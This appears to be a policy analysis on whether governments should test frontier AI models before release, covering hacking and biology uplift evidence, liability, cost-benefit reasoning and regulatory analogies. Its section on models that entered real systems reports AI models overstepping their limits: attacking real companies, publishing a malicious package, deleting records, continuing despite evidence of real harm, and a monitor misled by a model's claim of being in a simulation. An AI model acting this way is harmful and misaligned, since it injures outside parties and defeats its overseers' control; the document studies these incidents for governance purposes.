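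Other people suspected that Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview were marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one reader of the company's documents who thought the announcement seemed overhyped, complaining that nobody else could evaluate this powerful model and that it was unclear how much humans had contributed to the results. Sceptics also noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, a reply to criticism that his explainer video had been alarmist, even Wiblin put the chance that people had overstated Mythos Preview's abilities at 50/50.

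Britain's AI Security Institute could check some of this because Anthropic had given it access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field already improving quickly. But Quinn, reporting on the same tests, emphasised that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy partly answered that question eight months later, though for another company's models and with no defenders present.

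In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishes finding a weakness in software from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the weakness to make a program do something its owner has not authorised. An attacker needs both skills, which much of the debate had conflated.

To compare models on exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and measured each model's score against the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. According to the review, the two had looked so similar partly because some published comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Scores on several benchmarks were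 also too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models.

The evidence on finding weaknesses is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and companies that suddenly spend that much on looking for flaws will find more of them with almost any good model. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

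The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had run several AI scanners over their code before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

The sceptics were therefore about half right. Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but its advantage in finding them may have been mostly that it produced fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were not just hype, and that making them widely available would probably force companies to patch software much faster. Its index draws partly on scores that the developers published, so the review reduces but does not remove the need to trust them.

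### Attacks in the world

For most of 2026, nobody saw the rise in attacks that one would expect if models have become this good at hacking. As late as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the following months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had still not seen exploitation grow in step with the number of flaws companies were discovering.

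Three weeks later the agency's assessment had changed. On 24 November it said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers took agent software that security professionals had built to test their own defences, and ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

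None of the weaknesses under attack was new, and the agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools were also noisy, so defenders could detect them fairly easily. But they worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. They could now find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, similarly concludes that AI is likely to change the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but unlikely to change what they want.

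"Not novel" should offer little reassurance, because most organisations have old weaknesses. Many have escaped attack partly because finding those weaknesses took skilled people a long time. Once the search takes less skill and time, the same weaknesses cause more harm. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the agency, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term, because organisations cannot yet rely on automated defences to act on their own.

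This evidence bears only indirectly on the argument about frontier models. The NCSC published no count of attacks. The attackers it described were often using cheap open models, not the most capable ones, so a check on GPT-6.2 Astra before its release would have done little to stop them. The evidence is relevant mostly because open models have tended to trail the best closed ones by some months, so a government that learns what the best model can do now gets some warning of what attackers will have later. That may be why the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

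Expert opinion has moved in the same direction. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 International AI Safety Report discussed AI hacking in mostly hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition describes real incidents, including state-level groups using AI for partly autonomous attacks.

### Biology

The worry about biology is that a model might let someone without training make a dangerous pathogen. Researchers call the improvement a model gives its user "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Until 2026, the hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. Two much larger studies appeared in February 2026, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

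*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment from the summer of 2025. In a real laboratory, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups got safety training but no protocols and no human help.

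On the main measure, four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, so the study found no evidence that models helped. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with models came to think less of them as the weeks went on.

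However, only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, again with a range that includes no effect. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Models most likely helped modestly, but too little to get many novices to the end.

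Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer. The problems came from eight question sets, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had expert scores for four of the question sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

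That is a large effect, but the design was looser. The researchers randomly assigned only some of the participants, and everyone knew whether they had a model. Some participants had experience of testing language models, which most novices lack. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so the comparison with them needs some caution. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so the study partly measured how well people pass on a model's answers.

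The two studies are consistent if models are much better at explaining biology than at helping someone do laboratory work. A person can answer a question about a procedure correctly and still contaminate the sample. In the laboratory trial, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got the details wrong on a task that required more analysis. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the evidence on laboratory help mixed and suggests that models may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work.

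The laboratory trial is the more relevant of the two for judging the danger of an actual weapon, since an attacker has to do the physical work. But both studies used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier. The trial is good evidence that those models had not made virus-building easy for beginners. It can't show what effect the models of December 2026 have, particularly since some of the failures came from wrong answers that a better model might not give. Neither study tested whether models help people who already have training, who seem more likely to succeed in the first place.

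Developers have acted before the evidence was conclusive. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this result contributed to the stricter safeguards the company applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The precaution is defensible, but it also shows how much has depended on small trials run by companies.

### Models that entered real systems

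Until the summer of 2026, most of the public argument about loss of control concerned laboratory demonstrations and theory. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests. In a September article, Martin adds Google and Meta to the list and notes that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means.

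Anthropic had found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs, and it found a fourth in August. In each case an outside partner had built a hacking exercise and the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had in fact left the connection open. Anthropic described the results in a detailed assessment in September:

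- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
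- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. This happened in January, and Anthropic did not discover it for about seven months.

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. The models had written in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated, and the company largely accepted that they believed this. McKerchar, of the security firm Sophos, took a similar view of both companies' disclosures. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he argued that the Hugging Face breach was more a problem of containment than of an attacker, and that ordinary security measures would still have decided the outcome.

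By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points, editing the evidence the model saw to test whether its actions would change. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's actions, even when it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the same model were much more likely to interpret individual pieces of the evidence as signs of a real system when they saw them without the history. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way that let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

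The internal research model's good behaviour was less reliable when tested with the same method. It continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

Anthropic also stated that no model tried to hide what it had done, coordinated with other models or pursued a goal beyond its exercise. It thinks incidents like these are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack something, and it found that filters it ships with a public model would have blocked the three main incidents. Anthropic is judging its own products, but it did revise its verdict to a less flattering one, and it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. It also cites the incidents as a reason for a coordinated slowdown in frontier development, a policy it supports.

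A separate case is harder to blame on a configuration mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, again with the cyber safeguards off. The model therefore did not need to believe it was cut off from the internet to exceed its instructions.

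Newer models seem to behave less dangerously in tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The developers designed these tests themselves, around failures they already knew about. Anthropic admits that its earlier checks gave no warning of behaviour this serious, and it is cautious about applying simulated results to the real world.

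The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists three conditions for a severe case: ability, tendency and setting. The incidents are a good example of the setting and provide some evidence of a worrying tendency, though the tendency was to finish an assigned task at other people's expense rather than to escape human control. They provide little evidence of the ability to resist people trying to regain control, because nobody was trying to in these cases. The Claude runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time what Claude was doing.

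This last fact seems the most troubling, because a model doesn't have to evade oversight if nobody is looking. Reading the model's reasoning would not always have helped either. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, tested on the Mythos 5 record, missed the attack because it too accepted the model's firm claim that it was in a simulation.

### How strong is the evidence?

The grades below concern how well the evidence supports each claim, not how bad the outcome would be.

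| Claim | Grade | Main reason | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models can carry out serious hacking without human help | Strong | A government test and a private evaluator both found a steep rise | Repeated failure against networks with active defenders |
| AI is already increasing real attacks | Moderate | The NCSC reports a marked rise across several sectors | Published counts, and records of which models attackers used |
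| Models help novices make biological weapons | Weak to moderate | Large gains on computer tasks, no significant gain in the laboratory | A laboratory trial with current models and more participants |
| Models sometimes exceed their instructions and harm outsiders | Strong for tests without safeguards, weak for ordinary use | Models from four developers reached real systems | METR's findings, and monitoring of ordinary use |
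| A model could escape human control in a lasting way | Weak | The 2026 incidents involved no concealment or resistance that Anthropic could find | Evidence of models evading people who are trying to stop them |

Hacking is by far the strongest reason for governments to examine new models. Their hacking ability is well documented and growing quickly, and attackers are already using weaker versions of it. Sceptics object that test results do not show actual harm. That objection was strong in the spring of 2026 but has weakened somewhat since September, although nobody has yet tied the rise in attacks to the most capable models.

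The argument about biological weapons and lasting loss of control has to rest much more on the severity of the outcome than the argument about hacking does. That is reasonable, since a single success could kill a very large number of people and no government would want to wait for one as proof. But people who find the argument persuasive should acknowledge that the best laboratory trial so far found no significant effect.

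## Why check models before release rather than regulate uses or punish harm?

Governments allow most dangerous things to reach the public without examining them first. They jail burglars rather than restrict crowbars, set rules for particular uses such as surgery, and let people sue the maker of a faulty ladder. Even if frontier models are very dangerous, anyone who wants governments to test them before release has to explain why these other methods wouldn't be enough.

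Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave the explanation that most advocates still use. The 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. They included Sara Hooker, who a year later criticised compute thresholds, and not every author endorsed every claim. They argued that frontier models differ from other software because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards are hard to make reliable, and models spread. They mentioned only briefly that innovation can impose "negative externalities", meaning costs that fall on outsiders, but that idea has since become a large part of the case. Put together, the argument has five premises:

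1. Dangerous abilities can appear that the developer did not foresee.
2. Safeguards can fail after release.
3. Abilities spread quickly, and sometimes nobody can recall them.
4. Some harms are too large for anyone to compensate.
5. Developers do not bear the full cost of the harm their models do.

Someone should check a model before release if its abilities are hard to foresee, its safeguards don't stop all misuse, and it can't be recalled. That check shouldn't be left to the developer alone if the harm would exceed what the developer has to pay.

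### Do the premises hold?

In 2023, the evidence for unforeseen abilities came mostly from the way language models improved as developers made them larger. Overall performance rose smoothly, but particular skills, such as arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, sometimes jumped. Other researchers questioned whether these jumps were real or came from how the tests were scored. Anderljung and colleagues also made an argument that has held up better, which is that people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, for instance by asking it to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine.

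The events of 2026 support a weaker version of the premise, which is that people may know a dangerous ability is coming without knowing when. British officials had not expected any model to solve the Zero Energy range before 2027, and Anthropic's earlier checks had not revealed how recklessly some of its models would behave. But nobody should have been surprised that models learned to hack, since Anderljung and colleagues had listed hacking among the abilities to worry about, along with helping non-experts make weapons and evading human control. The weaker version is enough for the argument, because a developer who knows that an ability is coming still has to test whether the next model has it.

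The premise also creates a problem for the people who rely on it. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what a model can do. If Amodei is right, a review before release will miss some dangerous abilities however well officials conduct it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to keep monitoring models after release and to repeat the risk assessment when they learned something significant.

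The evidence still supports the premise that safeguards can be bypassed. In 2023 the known weaknesses were jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its limits, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Three years later, safeguards did little to hinder most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study. However, the developer of a closed model can repair a filter or block an account within hours. For these models, unreliable safeguards are as much a reason to monitor closely after release as to check beforehand.

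The decision to release a model matters most when it is hard to undo. Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, a language model, in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its weights on several websites. The next month, Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues collected these cases but acknowledged that they might not be typical. They also estimated that other developers commonly matched or beat a new result within one to two years. Open models now trail the best closed ones by some months, so the argument that capabilities spread quickly is stronger than when they made it.

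Some harms are too large to compensate, such as a pandemic that kills many of its victims. This is a reason to check models before release, but the evidence is weakest on whether frontier models make such a disaster appreciably more likely. The argument doesn't apply to most hacking, which does damage of a size that courts and insurers deal with routinely.

By standard economic reasoning, developers don't bear the full risk of their models, because a company that releases one early keeps the revenue while the risk is spread over everyone. Microsoft complains in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) that companies and countries are in a race "without rules". Developers do have reasons to be careful, including their reputations and the prospect of lawsuits, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public when it could have sold it. It is harder to say whether those reasons are sufficient.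 In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate's leaders in a letter that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. These groups campaign for regulation, but the EU's AI Office also found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient.

A check just before release may come too late, because the summer's incidents happened during testing, when the public could not yet use some of the models involved. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that companies often use more capable versions internally than they release to the public, while regulation mostly takes effect at release. ARI and its co-signatories want models examined before both internal and external deployment. The five premises mostly support this position, because a model that might break out of a test environment is dangerous from the day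 the company gives it tools.

### Would lawsuits do the job?

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, is the classic account of when safety rules work better than lawsuits. Under liability, a company chooses its own precautions and pays if it causes harm, and the prospect of paying makes it careful. Under regulation, officials set the precautions in advance. Shavell thought the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer can pay, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

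When a company understands its product better than officials do, that usually favours liability, because the company can choose better precautions. Developers know more than governments about how they built a model, but they may have no idea what a hostile state's hackers are planning or which piece of information a weapons programme lacks. Microsoft makes this argument for government testing, saying that official expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for the most advanced models. A sensible arrangement would therefore let officials test for the threats they understand without letting them design the model.

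Officials can also make mistakes. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for hacking ability and makes the final decision about which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards while the government keeps the final decision.

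Companies' limited ability to pay for harm is a strong reason to regulate when the potential harm is very large. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company with $50 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million because it can't lose more than it has. If a $200 million precaution would remove the risk, society would gain $800 million on balance, but a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Courts could not fix this by ordering full compensation, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid.

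Compulsory insurance would help a little. US nuclear operators must carry it, and under the Price-Anderson Act they also share the cost of a serious accident at any plant. But the combined fund is only around $16 billion, and operators also need licences. A large developer can pay for an ordinary data breach, so the threat of a lawsuit should work reasonably well in that case.

Victims also have to know whom to sue. If criminals use a stolen account or an open model to break into a hospital, the hospital may never find out which model they used, and if it does, the developer will argue that the criminals caused the harm. Even at Anthropic, nobody noticed for about seven months that a Claude model had broken into outside systems. *Guardrails for growth*, a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), lists inadequate liability and redress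 among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. In the US, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, warns that legal protections meant for traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their military models fail, even if the companies should have anticipated the risk.

Lawsuits cost slightly less to run than pre-release review of frontier models. Courts act only after somebody gets hurt, whereas a reviewer has to examine every model, including the harmless ones. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a government would review a modest number of releases. Liu acknowledges that adding an outside assessor takes time and money. She considers this manageable because the research centres she has in mind already have government contracts, technical staff and secure facilities.

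Under Shavell's conditions, therefore, whether liability is enough depends on the harm. It looks adequate for a breach that a victim can trace and a company can pay for, but hopeless for an engineered pandemic, where the defendant would be insolvent and the evidence might be gone.

Shavell concluded that societies should generally use both regulation and liability. He also thought that obeying the rules shouldn't automatically protect a company from being sued, because companies would then do only what the rules required, even when they knew of further risks. This bears on California's SB 813, which lets developers cite a government-approved audit in their defence. The Senate bill that Stan described would combine the two approaches by adding a duty of care to the power to block releases. Rules may also make liability work better. The November proposal argues that courts struggle to decide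 who is liable when there is no agreed standard for how much protection a dangerous model needs.

### A worked example

Whether review is worth its cost depends on how often it prevents something terrible. Suppose that it delays a release by 30 days, the longest period of early access that Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government before trusted partners get access. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the delay costs $600 million in lost revenue for the company and delayed benefits for its customers, that one release in 200 has a grave flaw, and that review averts half the harm such a flaw would cause.

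Let $p$ be the chance of a grave flaw, $r$ the share of the harm that review averts, $H$ the average harm from a grave flaw, and $C$ the cost of the delay. Review pays for itself if:

$$p \times r \times H > C$$

With the figures above:

$$H > \frac{\$600\text{ million}}{\frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1}{2}} = \$240\text{ billion}$$

This threshold is high. The average grave flaw would have to do $240 billion in harm, which is equivalent to about 18,000 deaths if preventing one is worth roughly $13 million, the value the US Department of Transportation uses. By comparison, the White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack often called the most expensive in history, did about $10 billion in damage.

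The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Invented assumptions | Harm needed for review to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 release in 200 flawed, half the harm averted, $600 million cost | $240 billion |
| The same, but 1 release in 20 flawed | $24 billion |
| The same as the first row, but 1 release in 2,000 flawed | $2.4 trillion |
| The same as the first row, but a tenth of the harm averted | $1.2 trillion |
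| The same as the first row, but $60 million cost | $24 billion |

The last row shows the case where officials test the model while the company is still preparing to launch, so review adds three days instead of 30.

However, $240 billion is an average, and one rare disaster can account for nearly all of it. If every grave flaw led to another NotPetya, review would save an expected $25 million per release, far less than its $600 million cost. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that covid-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. The same delay would be justified if, without review, one release in 11,500 caused a loss of that size.

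We can't learn from experience which side of that line we are on. Suppose companies release 30 frontier models a year. If one release in 2,000 would cause such a disaster, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 86%. If the figure is one in 20,000, the chance is about 98.5%. Review is clearly worthwhile in the first case and not in the second, but ten years without a disaster would tell us almost nothing about which case we are in. So people have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of dangerous abilities, and on their judgement about how those abilities translate into harm. Two reasonable people can agree on everything in the table and still disagree about review because one thinks an AI-assisted pandemic is ten times as likely as the other does.

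The example is crude in other ways too. The share of harm averted should include only harm that the developer's own tests would have missed, so it may be well below half. Delay can also do harm by keeping a useful model from people who would use it to defend their networks. On the other side, checks have value even if officials never stop a release, because what they learn from one model helps them prepare for the next. Advocates who cite only the size of a possible catastrophe and critics who cite only the harm from delay each leave out one side of the inequality.

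### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

People who support review often compare AI with industries in which the government already checks products before they are sold. The most popular comparison is with drugs, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine this comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They discuss "approval regulation", a form of prior approval in which the company must run a minimum set of experiments and the licence depends at least partly on the results.

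The comparison with drug approval has some merit. Patients can't tell by looking at a pill whether it works, and companies would have much less reason to run expensive trials if the law didn't require them. Much the same is true of AI models and their customers. But Carpenter and Ezell concluded that copying the drug system would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread from one place to another, and many parties are involved in building and using a model.

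A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer can update its model every week and a customer can connect it to new tools. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the patient, who also gets the benefit, while a cyberattack carried out with a model hurts people who never used it. AI testing also has to account for people who work hard to make the model dangerous, a problem drug trials don't face. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better testing methods and experience with other forms of AI regulation might overcome some of the difficulties, so their paper argues more against licensing right away than against ever doing it.

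Aircraft certification is a mature system of checks before release. Regulators ask manufacturers to show that a failure likely to destroy a large airliner is "extremely improbable", usually taken to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate this because they know how parts wear out and have decades of accident reports. AI developers have nothing comparable, and nobody can currently give a credible estimate of the chance that a model will attack the wrong target. Even in aviation, US regulators delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people. Mandatory review may achieve little if the government relies on the company to do it.

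Under the November proposal, government agencies would set hazard levels for AI, based on those the Department of Energy sets for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control sets for laboratories handling pathogens. The agencies would publish the levels within six months. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, and check whether the safeguards were strong enough as the companies built each model.

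The nuclear comparison is better than the drug one in at least one respect. Plutonium isn't sold to the public, so nuclear rules are mainly about containment, which is what failed in the summer of 2026. Examiners already inside the company could have looked at the test environments before the models escaped. But a model's hazard is harder to measure. Officials can classify a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, and a gram of plutonium will be about as dangerous next year as it is today. The nearest equivalent for a model is training compute, which is a poor guide to danger, and a new technique can suddenly make an old model more capable. Six months is not long to develop a reliable scale, though a rough one might still be better than letting each company invent its own.

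Mehta prefers a comparison with banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators looked at banks individually and missed risks that many of them shared. Review of one model at a time could make the same mistake, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on its competitors' too. Mehta proposes a shared reporting system and a score for how much damage a misaligned model could do:

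$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

Here $C$ is effective training compute, $A$ is how independently the model can act, and $R$ is how many systems and people it can reach. $A$ and $R$ run from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most extreme case. Models with higher scores need stronger safeguards, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. Because the factors multiply, a powerful model in a sealed environment would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum for $R$. The breach of Hugging Face's systems is a good argument for that minimum, since OpenAI's models were supposed to be sealed off too. But the inputs to Mehta's score are estimates, whereas banks hold capital in dollars and have long records of losses. The reporting system is probably the more useful part of the proposal, since, as Mehta notes, much less work has gone into making sure somebody acts on a dangerous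 finding than into making the finding.

### The case for regulating uses and building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think all of this focuses too much on the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, and their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

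Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety isn't a property that a model has by itself, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who wants it. A bank or a thief might ask a model for a persuasive email telling customers to update their account details, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. Making the model refuse would inconvenience the bank, and the thief could use another model. Email filters and bank security can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be close to where the harm would happen.

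Anderljung and colleagues accept much of this, and they also wrote that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development. But they disagree about what follows. Rules for particular uses work on hospitals, banks and airlines because regulators can find them and take away their licences. Regulators have no such power over criminals and hostile governments. Someone using a model to make a pathogen is already breaking the law, so another rule about permitted uses would make no difference.

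The email example is also one of the most favourable for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Businesses routinely send persuasive emails, but very few people have a legitimate need for help making a pathogen spread more easily. An overseer can learn more from testing the model alone when an ability has fewer innocent uses. Hacking is somewhere in between, because network defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

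A different argument for focusing on uses comes from companies that employ AI. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the organisation using a model should have the final say over what the model does there, because that organisation knows its contracts, its local laws and the consequences of a mistake. A developer with that power, Wang writes, would have "authority without consequence". Wang has an interest in this conclusion, having designed a system for recording and approving such actions. But Wang also accepts strong controls by developers on dangerous frontier abilities. That seems right. A hospital is better placed than OpenAI to decide whether a model may change a patient's prescription, but it cannot find out whether the model can also take over a computer network.

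Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that society has more time than people think, because organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers tried it in a hospital. This is a strong reason to keep checking AI in actual use, and a reason to distrust developers' own tests. The argument is less reassuring about misuse because, unlike hospitals, criminals don't need good evidence that a tool works before they use it, and they can profit from one that fails nine times out of ten.

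In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position and announced a research organisation, STABL, to work on it. They now say plainly that advanced AI is transformative and that they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think human and organisational change will limit the speed of its effects more than the technology will. They criticise people, including AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

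Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main illustration. Some people claim that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but think the second group should also ask how to make them faster without making them less safe. They want people to take the same approach to AI's dangers. They see making models behave well as only one of many defences, and argue that resilience, which they call the most neglected one today, "must become central". Resilience includes patching software faster, keeping backups that attackers can't reach, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and being able to make vaccines quickly.

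The attacks of autumn 2026 are good evidence for this view, since ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them and reviewing the newest frontier models would have done little to prevent them. If a government could do only one thing about AI-assisted hacking this winter, helping hospitals and small councils secure their networks would probably do more good than examining another model.

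### Can review buy time for resilience?

Resilience takes a long time to build. Organisations still run software with flaws reported years ago, and nobody can build a vaccine factory in a month. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that using AI to find flaws protects key services only if someone can work out which systems are affected and install the fixes. Review might provide some of that time. Kapoor and colleagues concede that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they object to people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself.

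OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. The company wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before powerful hacking abilities become widely available, and public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells the tools that defenders would use, but the reasoning is sound if defenders do fix the weaknesses in time.

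Delaying a model's release by 30 days accomplishes very little on its own, since most organisations can't repair their networks in that time. It helps more to tell the right people what the model can do and give them early access to it, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. A review that does this lets repairs start sooner, and its value depends on how many organisations act on the warning. If a government tested models but didn't share the results, it would delay their release for almost no benefit.

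Most of what the two sides want is therefore compatible. In the same document, Microsoft asks for both mandatory government testing and spending on resilience. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain may need a combination of targeted regulation, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, because each has limitations on its own. People concerned about resilience also have little reason to oppose requiring developers to hand over their test results, since defenders could use the information.

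However, testing and defence compete for the same small group of experts, so a country that assigns its best security engineers to examine models has fewer protecting its power grid. Holding back a model also keeps it from defenders unless they get early access, and then officials have to choose which hospitals and companies should get it. The two approaches conflict most over prior approval. Someone who thinks safety comes from many separate defences will be wary of relying on one office to make the right decision about every model, and will want people to have good tools even if some misuse them.

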